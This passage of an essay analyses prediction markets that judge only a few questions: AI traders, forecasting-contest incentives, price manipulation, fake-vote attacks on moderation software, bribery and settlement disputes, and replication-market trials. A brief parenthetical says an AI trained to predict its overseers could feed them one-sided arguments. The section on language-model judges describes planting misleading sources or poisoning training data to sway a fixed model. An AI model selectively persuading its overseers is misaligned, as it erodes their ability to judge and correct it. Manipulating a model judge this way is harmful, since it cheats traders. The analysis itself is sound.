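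These numbers seem to conflict with Christiano's view that there is no minimum amount of ground truth that a forum needs, though he did name two practical limits. Moderators have to make some rulings so that serious bettors can learn how moderators behave, although the forum could supply this information in other ways. Rulings also have to move money from bad predictors to good ones. He didn't think this mattered for a small forum, because people who predict badly will lose their money elsewhere. One reader was unconvinced and expected any solution to need many more rulings by trusted people.

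Christiano is right about incentives. A bettor who already understands the moderator will bet sensibly at any judging rate above zero if the stakes are high enough. But his second point holds only if skill carries over from one subject to another. Someone who has made money on elections may have no idea what Samantha thinks of small samples, and it would take a few hundred of Samantha's verdicts to show that a bettor can predict her. A forum with a new moderator would have to start that record again.

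### Can AI traders make thin markets work?

Gooen had doubts about markets on this scale, partly because of funding. In 2018 he said he hadn't seen prediction markets well subsidised for even a few dozen useful questions, and his scheme would need thousands.

Buterin agreed that small markets often fail, which is why he put his hopes in AI traders. In the essay that Marginal Revolution quotes, he also mentions a problem many people have raised, which is that most questions don't attract enough naive traders for skilled ones to win money from.

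Evidence from existing exchanges gives reason for pessimism. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) examines betting on the 2024 US elections. Kalshi's prices beat every poll-based forecast in the presidential race and the seven battleground states. But in 24 contests for the House of Representatives, which drew less than $250,000 in total, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight did better, with an average squared error of 0.192 to Kalshi's 0.241. Always guessing 50% would have scored 0.25, so Kalshi's prices in those contests contained very little information. Kalshi had opened these markets only six days before the election, which may have contributed.

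Their data also suggest that frequent traders were missing. Traders who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of Kalshi's election volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of where they lived. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. A market too small to attract frequent traders will reflect the hopes of one-time traders, and it will also be cheap to manipulate.

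*Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) compares the largest markets on Polymarket. A week before settlement, the price was on average about 8 cents away from the final answer in markets with a lot of attention, and about 18 cents away in those with less. Some of this gap may be because the neglected questions were harder. Even the neglected markets had nearly $6 million of volume each, so the comparison is weak evidence about a market with $10.

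Prices also go wrong in different ways for different subjects. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that prices on political questions are often too close to 50%, and recommends considering the topic, the time to settlement and the size of the trades when interpreting prices. For a market on a panel's opinions, nobody would know how to correct the prices until the panel had delivered enough verdicts.

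The AI traders have become good forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The comparison is somewhat imperfect because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. But the Metaculus results from the same summer also show almost no gap between the best bots and the professionals.

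ForecastBench gives its forecasters the current market price for questions that come from prediction platforms. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 forecasters and found none that reliably beat the price they had been given. Most would have done better by copying it. This is bad news for anyone who wants to make money on large exchanges, but it matters less here, because a question that nobody else has studied has no good price to copy, and an AI trader only has to improve on the market maker's starting guess.

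In *TimeSeek* (2026), seven of the ten models tested were more accurate than the market when the price was near 50%, but less accurate when it was far from 50%. When Claude disagreed with a price near 50% by more than 20 percentage points, it was closer to the truth in 81% of cases. When it disagreed that strongly with a price far from 50%, it was closer in only 20%. This suggests that an AI trader should be bold in untouched markets and cautious about prices that other traders have already moved.

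More AI traders don't help as much as one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) put ten AI traders into a market with Hanson's logarithmic market maker. Far more often than chance would allow, nearly all of them were right or nearly all of them were wrong. If the errors of any two traders have a correlation of ρ, N traders are worth about

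N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten traders are worth fewer than two, and a thousand are worth hardly more. An organiser who sees the price settle after a thousand AI trades shouldn't take this as a sign that a thousand minds agree.

An AI trader needs a good betting strategy as well as good forecasts. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) gave the same AI forecasts to different trading programs and found that explicit rules about which trades to make, their size and how much to risk materially improved the results, though the sample was small. There is also some anecdotal support for AI traders in obscure markets. One person who runs an AI trader on Manifold, a play-money site, estimates that its winnings, many of them from niche markets, are worth about as much as the $10 a week spent on its computing.

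None of these tests asked an AI to predict a deliberation. Even with AI traders, a sponsor who judges a smaller share of questions has to offer a larger subsidy on each one she judges. Suppose she wants traders to work as hard on each question as they would for a $10 subsidy in an ordinary market. If she judges only 0.01% of a million questions, she has to be ready to pay up to $100,000 on each of the 100 she judges, or $10 million altogether. If a one-cent subsidy is enough, the total falls to $10,000. So Buterin's plan becomes affordable only if a useful forecast costs cents or less, and it isn't yet known how much a trader can find out about a scientific paper for a cent.

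### Tournaments with one prize

If AI systems do most of the forecasting, organisers may not need a market. They could ask each system for its probabilities and combine the answers, as Gooen proposes doing with people. Forecasters wouldn't have to put up a deposit or find a trading partner. But someone would still have to pay them, and the usual method, a prize for the top scorer, works especially badly when few questions are judged.

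In an example from *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), two forecasters put the chance of an event at 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she says 0.95 instead, she wins if it does happen. The Kaggle basketball winner did this systematically by modelling the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searching for the submission with the best chance of a prize.

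More verdicts make exaggeration riskier. Suppose 100 people enter a contest in which every question has a 70% chance of a yes verdict, and they all know it. If everyone says 70%, each has a 1% chance of the prize. If one of them instead says 80% on every question, she wins outright when more than three quarters of the verdicts are yes.

| Judged questions | Chance that the exaggerator wins |
| --- | --- |
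| 1 | 70% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 100 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% |

With 100 verdicts, the number Buterin suggests, exaggerating still makes her eleven times as likely to win. Exaggeration doesn't always harm the organisers. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which the plain average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones. But they point out that better ways of combining forecasts beat a plain average and can make use of honest reports.

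Their own remedy is to award the prize by a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. For a single question and n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

(1/n) × (1 + own score − average score of the others)

The event's true probability is 0.5, and Alice said 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. If the top score wins, Alice has no chance. Under the lottery, her chance of winning is 39% whether or not the event happens, while Bob and Charlie average 31% each. Alice can't improve her chance by lying, because it rises in step with her quadratic score. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, as with payment in lottery tickets.

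For a contest with many questions, the organisers can average these chances and draw one winner. That keeps everyone honest, but no forecaster can have more than a 2/n chance of winning, so in a field of 100 even a perfect forecaster will lose at least 98% of the time. The organisers can instead hold a separate lottery for each judged question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster then becomes more likely to win as more questions are judged. However, the proof that this version keeps people honest assumes that news about one question wouldn't change a forecaster's mind about another. That is doubtful with a single judge like Samantha, since one harsh verdict suggests that others will follow.

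Holding a lottery for every question also takes a lot of verdicts. Suppose the organisers want a 95% chance of picking someone whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best, out of 100 forecasters. Frongillo and colleagues prove that about 1,500 verdicts are always enough if everyone is honest and the top score wins, and that about 440,000 are enough with the lotteries. These are worst-case figures, so a real contest may need far fewer, but the Kaggle contest had the equivalent of only 2,278 events. Frongillo and colleagues therefore suggest a compromise, in which the odds of winning depend smoothly on each forecaster's total score. Forecasters may still misreport their beliefs slightly, but any report further than a set distance from their real belief lowers their chance of winning. The number of verdicts required grows no faster than it would with honest forecasters.

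Buterin's distilled human judgement uses the mixture of entries that best fits the jury's answers, so it doesn't have to pick a winner. This protects the published answers quite well. In the contest above, with 100 verdicts, the best mixture of the 70% and 80% entries would come out at about 72% on average. The method is less effective at encouraging honesty. If the organisers divided the prize by each entry's weight in the mixture, the exaggerator would receive about 18% of it on average, compared with 1% if she had told the truth. She gains by differing from the others, since another 70% entry would add nothing to the mixture.

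The mixture can also fit the jury's answers by luck, particularly when there are more entries than verdicts. Organisers can guard against this by testing the mixture on verdicts they have set aside, but that leaves fewer for choosing the weights. They could instead weight everyone equally, but that can reduce accuracy. In the Metaculus tournament, the team of the ten best bots scored almost as well as the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question below them.

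## How can traders distort the price or the verdict?

Once people act on the prices, some traders will care more about a price's effects than about winning their bets. An author may want her paper to look sound, and a scammer may want his post to stay visible. Such a trader can buy shares until the price suits him, or he can bet as usual and then try to change the verdict.

### What a false price costs

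Suppose a moderator has a 50% chance of approving a scammer's post, and the scammer buys 1,000 Yes shares at an average of 70 cents. He has overpaid by 20 cents a share. If the forum judges every post, this costs him $200 on average. If it judges 1% of posts and refunds all other bets, it costs him $2 on average, and 99 times out of 100 the inflated price determines what readers see.

In general, if the false price is worth G to him and he loses L on average when the forum judges the post, the scheme pays when

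(1 − q) × G > q × L

With L = $200, G has to be more than about $22 at a judging rate of 10%, about $2 at 1%, and two cents at 0.01%.

Rare judging also discourages traders from correcting a manipulated price. If Hanson's market maker runs the market with b = 100, someone who pushes a fair price of 50 cents up to 70 loses $8.72 on average when the post is judged, and whoever pushes it back gains the same amount. At a judging rate of 1%, the average loss and gain both shrink to about nine cents, and few people will check a stranger's post for nine cents.

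Larger stakes bring the scammer's cost back up. If the organisers pay for a market 100 times as deep, he needs 100,000 shares to have the same effect, and his average loss is $200 again. He also has to put down $70,000, although honest traders have to risk more money too.

The verdicts are unlikely to expose him. If he inflates the prices of 20 posts and the forum judges 1% of posts, there is an 82% chance that it judges none of his. Even if it judges one, a single rejection at a price of 70 cents doesn't prove that he cheated.

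### Do other traders push the price back?

Economists have usually argued that prediction markets can withstand manipulation, because traders can profit by betting against a manipulator. Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested this in a laboratory in 2006. Each share would pay one of three amounts. The experimenters ruled out one wrong amount for half the traders and the other wrong amount for the rest, so the traders together had enough information to know the right one. In some sessions, some traders earned a bonus that rose with the median price. The others knew that these traders would try to push the price up and allowed for it, and the manipulation failed.

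A follow-up experiment by Oprea, Porter and others added onlookers, who watched the market and guessed what the shares were worth. Manipulators earned a bonus for each onlooker who guessed a particular answer. They tried to move the price, but the onlookers' guesses were no less accurate.

Manipulators might even help. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models traders who are unsure what price a manipulator wants. The more uncertain they are, the more they can gain by researching and trading against him, so more of them do it and the average price can become more accurate. The manipulator's losses pay for this research, though, and he loses almost nothing when judging is rare and stakes are ordinary.

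In both laboratory experiments, the manipulators bore their own trading losses. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) removed that cost in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*. Eight traders each received a hint about whether a share would pay 100 or nothing, and each hint had a two-thirds chance of being right. A single manipulator knew the answer and had four times as much cash as any of them. The experimenters paid him only according to how much onlookers bet on the wrong outcome.

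Without a manipulator, the correlation between the average price and the price justified by all the hints together was 0.69, or 0.59 when the traders had more cash. In the session with manipulators it was 0.02. Deck and colleagues ran only one session of 20 rounds for each version and designed the experiment to favour the manipulator, so the exact numbers don't mean much. But an organiser who judges 1% of questions and refunds bets on the rest comes close to recreating their design, because a manipulator gets his money back 99 times out of 100.

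The best evidence from a real exchange comes from *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), in which Rasooly and Rozzi picked 817 markets on Manifold. People there trade in a play currency, which at the time they could donate to charity at 100 units to the dollar. In a randomly chosen third of the markets, Rasooly and Rozzi bought Yes shares until the price rose by five percentage points. In another third they bought No shares until it fell by five, and they left the rest alone. They then tracked the gap between the average prices in the first two groups.

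| Time since the trade | Gap between the groups |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the distortion remained after two months. Moving a price cost at most about $2, because the researchers skipped any market where it would have cost more than 200 units. A follow-up in 110 markets, where traders could exchange their winnings for dollars, gave similar results. The researchers moved prices by four points at an average cost of $15.72, and prices in the two groups still differed when they stopped recording them about a week later.

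Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders. Markets with an above-median number of traders undid 33% of the push within a week, and the others undid 17%. Markets whose question was also on Metaculus undid 47%, compared with 23% for other markets, presumably because traders had another estimate to compare the price with. Several of these differences are only weakly significant, but they are all in the same direction.

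Rasooly and Rozzi also simulated a market with 11 cautious traders whose opinions never change. After the price was pushed from 50 to 55 cents, it fell only about 40% of the way back, because undoing the rest would have required the traders to risk more than they wanted to. When the traders treated the price as evidence, it recovered less, and when they trusted it completely, it didn't recover at all.

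A market on what Samantha would think of one paper has all of these weaknesses: few traders, no second site to compare with, and a price seen mostly by people who haven't read the paper. Rasooly and Rozzi's main experiment covered 817 markets and left out any with fewer than ten traders, so a market this small might do worse than those they tested. They also suspect that a push of a given size would last longer in a market with very high stakes, because it would cost more to undo and would look more like the work of an informed trader. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, larger stakes deter manipulation but make the damage last longer when it does happen.

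Paul Christiano was more hopeful. He expected the two sides of a disagreement to bet enough to pay for a verdict, so a manipulator who kept pushing the price would help fund the verdict against him. But this also requires someone to notice the false price and bet against it.

Even the possibility of manipulation can make a market less useful. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), participants acting as managers used market prices to make decisions. When the managers suspected manipulation, they relied on the prices too little and chose worse policies, even if nobody had manipulated anything.

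### Fake voters

An attacker can mislead the software in Christiano's virtual moderation without buying shares. The software learns from readers' votes which comments the moderator would hide, and Wei Dai described how to exploit this. The attacker opens several accounts and finds, or posts, comments that the moderator is sure to hide. His accounts vote on these in a fixed pattern. For example, the first always votes up and the second always votes down. The software learns that this pattern means "hide". When he wants to get rid of an honest comment, his accounts vote on it in the same pattern.

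Christiano replied that, with the right kind of learning algorithm, predictions over any fixed series of comments are guaranteed to be nearly as good as if the algorithm had ignored the fake accounts from the start. False votes therefore can't do much harm on average, although an attacker who also posts comments can make prediction harder. Christiano thought the forum would be no worse off in total than if the attacker had just flooded it with junk comments.

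I think Dai had the better of this exchange. Suppose the attacker posts 1,000 junk comments and then uses the pattern to hide one honest comment. The software gets 1,000 comments right and one wrong, which is an excellent average, but the attacker chose the one it got wrong. Dai similarly said the analysis had left out attackers who can post as well as vote, and who want the power to hide particular comments on a forum that otherwise works normally. He considered such attackers common. He also suggested that an attacker could generate so much junk that ordinary readers would tire of voting it down, leaving the software with only the fake votes to learn from.

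Christiano accepted that his scheme might increase the incentive to post junk. He said he hadn't claimed in his original post that it was secure, and that it was worth trying because little was at stake and existing sites were already insecure. If at least a tenth of users are honest, each honest user deals with only a modest amount of junk. To keep the honest share that high, a site could charge for new accounts or admit people through real friendships.

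*Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions* (Dai, 2016) offered a better fix by adding Vitalik Buterin's compulsory opening bet. Christiano agreed that this deposit solves the problem and that a market alone doesn't, because somebody still has to spend money on informative bets. But the deposit has to be large enough. Suppose the moderator rules on 1% of comments, and the software needs ten rulings to learn the false pattern. The attacker must then post about 1,000 comments. With a 50-cent deposit that he loses only when the moderator rules against him, he ties up $500 but loses only about $5 to gain the power to hide other people's comments. A much larger deposit would deter him, but one reader warned that a forum that demands deposits will get very few comments.

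### Working on the judges

A trader who holds 1,000 Yes shares gains $1,000 if he turns a no verdict into a yes. Rare judging gives little protection against this, because he can promise the judge a bribe that he pays only if her question comes up. It can even make corrupting the judge more profitable. If the organisers judge 1% of questions and multiply the stakes by 100 to make the price more expensive to distort, he may hold 100,000 shares, and a single verdict is then worth $100,000 to him.

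Bettors have already tried to change a market's verdict by pressuring journalists. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that a missile had hit central Israel. Polymarket had a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and some people who had bet against a strike threatened to kill him if he didn't rewrite the story (Fabian, 2026, *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*). At least one bettor offered him a share of the profits (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and another offered a fellow journalist part of the winnings for getting Fabian to change the report (Fox News, 2026). Fabian was frightened enough to consider changing it, but he stood by his report and went to the police.

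In another case, the problem was inside the organisation that provided the answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, to be settled by the Institute for the Study of War's maps. A few hours before settlement, the map falsely showed the town as captured. The contract paid out on yes, and then the Russian advance disappeared from the map. The institute called the change unapproved and fired a staff member. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the cheater won several hundred thousand dollars.

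A judge who can bet on her own verdict has a motive to distort it even if nobody bribes her. If she chooses the verdict to suit her bet, the price and the verdict are both worthless. If she bets on the verdict she would have reached anyway, the price becomes more accurate, which is why Astral Codex Ten considers insider trading bad for other traders but good for people who want information. In a market with rare verdicts, however, other traders earn money only on judged questions, and if the judge takes that money, they have no reason to study the rest.

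Judges can also distort verdicts without meaning to, by looking at the price. Suppose the chance of a yes verdict would be p if the judge saw no price, but she gives weight w to the market price m, so that it becomes

(1 − w)p + wm

Suppose the judge would have a 50% chance of saying yes if she ignored the price (p = 50%), but she gives the price half the weight in her verdict (w = 0.5). A manipulator who pushes the price to 70 cents then raises the chance of a yes to 60%. He overpays by 10 cents a share instead of 20, and anyone who bets against him can expect to make half as much as if the judge ignored the price. If the judge follows the market completely, the chance of a yes equals the price, whatever the price is. The organisers would then see verdicts that agree well with the prices and conclude that the traders were skilled.

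Persuasion is the hardest kind of influence to deal with, because some of it is welcome. Ozzie Gooen's predictors can write up evidence for Samantha, and a trader with Yes shares has good reason to send her every argument for yes, including ones he knows are weak, and none for no. (An AI trained to predict its overseers could have a similar incentive.) A reader of Dai's post raised the problem of people who profit from their influence over moderators. Christiano was optimistic about handling people who spend money to mislead the software, but he admitted that this problem seemed harder to address convincingly. His proposal for Alice and Bob helps a little, since Judy hears from both sides and each of them loses money by making claims she would reject. But it doesn't help if Alice is the better debater, and traders will then price in her skill.

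### Disputes over settlement

When traders on Polymarket challenge a result, the holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on it. Voters on the losing side forfeit coins to those on the winning side, so voters try to side with the majority. The true answer is the natural one to agree on, and holders also want people to trust the system because their coins would otherwise lose value. But this resembles settling a market by its own average price, because each voter earns money by predicting how the others will vote.

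The best-known dispute was over whether President Zelensky of Ukraine would wear a suit, which he had vowed not to do until the war was over. He went to the Pope's funeral in a smart jacket that most news organisations refused to call a suit, and the voters decided on no. Later he went to a NATO summit in an outfit that the BBC and others did call a suit. The market first settled as yes, but UMA holders disputed that and the final answer was no. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, writes in a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* that more than $200 million was at stake. Astral Codex Ten puts the figure at over $100 million and argues that the voters were honestly torn between their own earlier ruling and the newspapers. Hall is more concerned that large UMA holders can vote on contracts they have bet on.

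Voting power is also very concentrated. In June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket contract on peace with Iran was stuck in a dispute (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). The contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities, while the United States and Iran had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Anonymous coin holders had to decide the outcome, and nine of them controlled half the votes.

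Astral Codex Ten counts only one of the disputes it describes as a real breakdown. In March 2025, traders who had bet that Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting. They then pressed for a yes, arguing that an earlier apparent agreement had counted after all. With two minutes left, an employee recommended voting no. Voters almost always follow such recommendations, but it was too late for them to change their votes. Polymarket saw that yes was winning and didn't want to be seen on the losing side, so it switched its recommendation to yes, and 99% of the final vote was for yes.

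These cases are a small share of all markets. Polymarket settles about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi nearly five thousand. Most disputes are about vague wording. In January 2026, for example, American forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, but Polymarket decided that this wasn't an "invasion", because the rules defined one as an attempt to establish control over territory.

A market on considered judgments avoids part of this problem. If the question is whether a named panel would say that Zelensky wore a suit, the panel's answer settles it, and traders have no grounds to complain that the panel got the facts wrong. Polymarket's traders also bet on the judges' opinion, though they didn't agree to. Hall describes prices when settlement is distorted as a murky mixture of the event's real probability and guesses about how the judges will rule.

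### Language models as judges

Hall proposes having a language model settle contracts. When a market opens, its creator would record on a blockchain the exact model version and prompt, and the sources the model may consult. Traders could inspect all of this before they bet. At settlement, the recorded model would run with that prompt, and its answer would decide who gets paid. The model would hold no coins and have no money on the outcome, and nobody could change the rules halfway through.

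An AI judge can still make mistakes, but Hall argues in an a16z crypto article that it only needs to be predictable, because traders can account for consistent errors. Attackers could plant false stories in the sources it reads, so he wants it to use many different ones. They could also try to corrupt its training data, but would have to do so long before the contract existed. Traders will struggle to compare contracts if every market uses a different model and prompt, so Hall suggests testing AI judges on small contracts first and agreeing on standard settings later. A reader of the article added that a model can help when the evidence is ambiguous, but not when no authoritative source exists.

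The proposal suits questions about events better than questions that call for judgment. Nobody can run the model in advance on next month's election, because the news it needs doesn't exist yet. But if the question is whether a published paper is sound, and the model will consult only sources that already exist, any trader can run the recorded model today and bet on its answer. The organisers could also run it on every paper, which would make the market unnecessary.

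A fixed model is also easy to practise on. Someone who wants to plant a misleading article can try a thousand versions on his own copy of the model and publish the one that works, which he couldn't do with a human panel. Keeping the prompt secret would make this harder, but then traders would no longer know in advance how the contract will be settled, which was one of the main reasons to use a fixed model.

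Astral Codex Ten mentions a more modest proposal, in which language models write the rules and people still apply them. A model can list hundreds of odd cases in advance, which people would find tedious. This could have helped with the suit, but it would help little with a question like whether a charity's project was worth its cost, because people disagree about that even when the wording is clear.

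### Protecting the verdict

If organisers draw both the questions and the judges after trading closes, and keep the judges' names secret until they publish the verdict, a briber doesn't know whom to approach. Threats like the ones against Fabian also become harder. But the judges know they have been chosen, and a dishonest one could look for bettors willing to pay her. Hiding who holds which shares helps prevent this.

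The larger the panel, the less each bribe can affect the verdict. Suppose jurors vote independently, each honest juror is equally likely to vote either way, and the majority decides. Someone with 100,000 Yes shares bribes one juror to vote Yes.

| Jurors | Chance of yes after the bribe | What the bribe is worth to him |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | $50,000 |
| 9 | 64% | $13,700 |
| 101 | 54% | $4,000 |

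If each juror wanted $5,000 to cheat, a trader could profit from bribing members of the panel of nine, but not from bribing any number of the panel of 101. Judging only a few questions makes large panels affordable, because a hundred people deliberating on one question in a hundred cost about as much as one person deliberating on all of them. But the votes must be independent and roughly equal in weight. If nine people hold half the votes in a system with thousands of voters, it is almost as easy to corrupt as a panel of nine.

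Organisers can stop jurors from following the market by hiding the prices from them. This is easy if jurors get only the paper, but harder if they search the internet or if the market is famous. Organisers can also require traders to submit any arguments through a shared file that the other side can answer, so that nobody can lobby a juror in private.

A ban on trading by judges is hard to enforce when traders are anonymous. On Polymarket, a trader called AlphaRaccoon got 22 of 23 questions about Google searches right and made $1 million. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the trader was almost certainly a Google insider, but nobody has been able to find out who. To make a ban work, an organiser has to know who the traders are or limit how much anyone can bet. Under Hanson's 1990 design, judges instead risk losing part of their fee if a later appeal overturns their verdict.

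Buterin has also argued that bribery pays less when influence is spread over many decisions. Someone who wants a particular grant would pay a lot to a judge who decides that grant. In distilled human judgement, the jury's answers only decide which mixture of entries will answer the rest of the list. A juror who lies about one question shifts the mixture slightly and has little control over how this affects any particular grant, so someone who wants one grant gains very little by bribing a juror. But a company that wants every study of its product to look sound might pay for a small shift in its favor across thousands of answers.

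## What happened when such schemes were tried?

The largest trials come from research on whether the results of published experiments can be reproduced. To test an experiment, a second team repeats it with new participants, often several times as many as in the original. This takes months and costs thousands of dollars, so scientists have tried betting on the result first. The verdict v is usually 1 if the repeat finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original, and 0 otherwise. Because nobody has to weigh arguments to reach that verdict, these markets are a good test of whether people can forecast an expensive answer, but a weaker test of whether they can forecast someone's judgment.

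### Every study repeated

*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of repeating 21 experiments from those two journals. Traders bet on whether each result would replicate. They knew that every bet would settle, so the results show what such a market can do when every question is judged. Thirteen of the 21 studies (62%) replicated, and the average price had been 63 cents. Counting a price above 50 cents as a prediction of success, the market was right about 18 of the 21.

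Three other projects of this kind did less well. All four projects ran for about two weeks with Hanson's logarithmic market maker and paid traders in tokens they could exchange for dollars. *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences* reports that, across the four, forecasters on average overestimated the share of studies that would replicate by about ten percentage points. *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) breaks down the results for all 103 studies.

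| Market's prediction | Studies | Prediction was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will replicate | 72 | 47 (65%) |
| Won't replicate | 31 | 28 (90%) |
| Total | 103 | 75 (73%) |

A low price was therefore a reliable sign that a study would fail a new test, but a high price was weak evidence that it would pass. The same article describes this as unfortunate, because it would be more useful to know which studies people can rely on without paying for a new test. An organiser who uses prices in place of verdicts has the same problem, since she won't test most of the studies with high prices.

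A newer market had similar results. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between prices and outcomes (95% interval 0.07 to 0.69). They concluded that markets can predict replications to some extent, but that running the replications is much more informative.

### Studies chosen by price

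Holzmeister and colleagues used market prices to choose which studies to repeat, and repeated 26 of 41, a judging rate of 63%. They gave 162 social scientists $50 each in tokens to trade with. Ten of the 12 studies with the highest prices replicated, compared with four of the 12 with the lowest. If we treat the high-priced studies as predicted successes and the low-priced ones as predicted failures, 18 of the 24 predictions (75%) were correct.

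The traders had also answered a survey before the market opened. The average squared error was 0.188 for market prices and 0.202 for average survey answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. So trading may have added little to what the organisers could have learned from the survey alone.

This trial can't show whether traders neglected the questions unlikely to be settled. Seventeen studies had final prices in the middle of the range, and the organisers tested only two of them. Neither replicated, but two results are too few to measure the accuracy of the other 15 prices.

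The trial's results depended heavily on how the organisers defined a verdict. Holzmeister and colleagues also tried a rule under which a study fails if the new effect differs significantly from the original one. This changed nine of the 26 verdicts. Only six of the 12 highest-priced studies passed, compared with nine of the 12 lowest-priced ones, so the market would have seemed to predict worse than chance. Part of the reason is that small original studies give imprecise estimates, which a new result is unlikely to contradict. The traders had no reason to consider this, because the organisers had told them to predict statistical significance.

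### Three thousand claims and 37 replications

Replication Markets is the closest thing to a large market with rare judging. It was part of SCORE, a programme run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, to find quick ways of rating the credibility of social science. Starting in 2019, forecasters priced 3,000 claims in ten rounds of about 300. *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019) said that an independent team would choose about 200 claims at random for testing, and that payouts would total more than $100,000.

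*Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021) describes the team's plan to repeat about 100 studies with new data, or 3.3% of the total, and to check about 100 more using existing data. At first, only the studies repeated with new data would settle bets. Forecasters didn't know which claims the team would choose.

If the team didn't test a claim, both its Yes shares and its No shares paid nothing, a rule that would normally leave a market without buyers. The organisers avoided the problem by giving each trader 300 free points per round and cancelling any that she didn't invest. With a judging rate of q, a point spent on Yes shares at price m returns, on average,

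q × p / m

points to a trader who puts the chance of success at p. A point spent on No returns q × (1 − p) / (1 − m). Since q appears in both, Yes is the better purchase exactly when p is above m. At a price of 50 cents, a trader who believes 70% can expect 0.047 points from Yes and 0.020 from No. Both are terrible investments, but a point she keeps is worth nothing.

The organisers set aside about $900 for each claim they expected to test and divided each round's money in proportion to the points traders earned. This came to about $30 per listed claim, shared among everyone who had bet on it correctly, so a trader had little reason to study any one paper closely. She also couldn't correct many prices, because with the organisers' settings, moving one from 50 to 60 cents took about 32 points. At that rate, 300 points covered nine of the 300 claims in a round.

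One of the best traders behaved in a way that fits these incentives. He finished first in six of the ten market rounds after skimming 2,578 papers for about two and a half minutes each. In that time he could notice a small sample or a far-fetched claim, but could hardly find a mistake in the analysis.

Traders may also have guessed which claims the team would test, since repeating an online survey is much easier than following families for ten years. They had a reason to guess, because a claim that looks twice as likely to be tested is worth twice as much per point. In the first five rounds, the organisers asked forecasters how likely each claim was to be chosen. They also planned to check whether traders had invested more in the claims that the team tested.

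The organisers had to change the rules. From the sixth round they also paid on tests that used similar existing data, and they reduced the prize money to $750 per tested claim. Then the pandemic delayed the replications, and when Gordon submitted his thesis in 2021 he still had no results to check the forecasts against. Traders with real money locked up might have given up by then, but these traders had spent only free points.

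The full results, published in 2026 in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, cover 274 claims from 164 papers. Of the papers, 49% replicated, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The average market price in the early rounds had been about 50 cents, so traders were roughly right about the overall rate. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* measured accuracy on individual claims using 37 independent replications with large samples, 1.2% of the 3,000.

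The market's forecasts were right 73% of the time, which is the median across several ways of calculating them (the range was 68% to 76%). About 76% of the time, a study that replicated had a higher forecast than one that didn't. In a separate project, repliCATS, small groups discussed the same claims before giving probabilities. The groups ranked studies just as well but were right slightly less often, at 68%.

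| Trial | Claims forecast | Claims tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camerer and colleagues | 21 | 21 | 86% right |
| That trial and three similar ones combined | 103 | 103 | 73% right |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 28 | 28 | Correlation of 0.43 |
| Holzmeister and colleagues | 41 | 26 | 75% right on the 24 chosen by price |
| Replication Markets | 3,000 | 37 | 73% right |

Replication Markets tested about one claim in eighty and was as accurate as the four earlier projects, which tested every claim. But with only 37 results, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 57% to 85%, so judging rarely could have made the forecasts considerably less accurate without this showing in the figures.

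It is also unclear how much the traders contributed. The market maker opened each claim at 80, 40 or 30 cents, depending on the original study's p-value, which measures how surprising its result would be if there were no real effect. This rule had been about 70% accurate on earlier data, so the prices might have been nearly as accurate if nobody had traded. Gordon also found that in the earlier markets, 95% of the reduction in error came within the first 31 hours, after which trading added more noise than information.

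The forecasts were much cheaper than replications. In the comments under the 2019 invitation, a project member put the cost at about $660 per forecast, mostly for salaries, and about $10,000 per replication. At those prices, forecasting 3,000 claims and replicating 100 of them would cost about $3 million, while replicating all 3,000 would cost about $30 million. The project member hoped to bring the cost of a forecast below $100.

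The same methods may do worse on unfamiliar subjects. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), groups discussed 100 claims from early papers about the pandemic and forecast whether they would replicate. Experienced participants' average accuracy, measured against 29 new replications, was only 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

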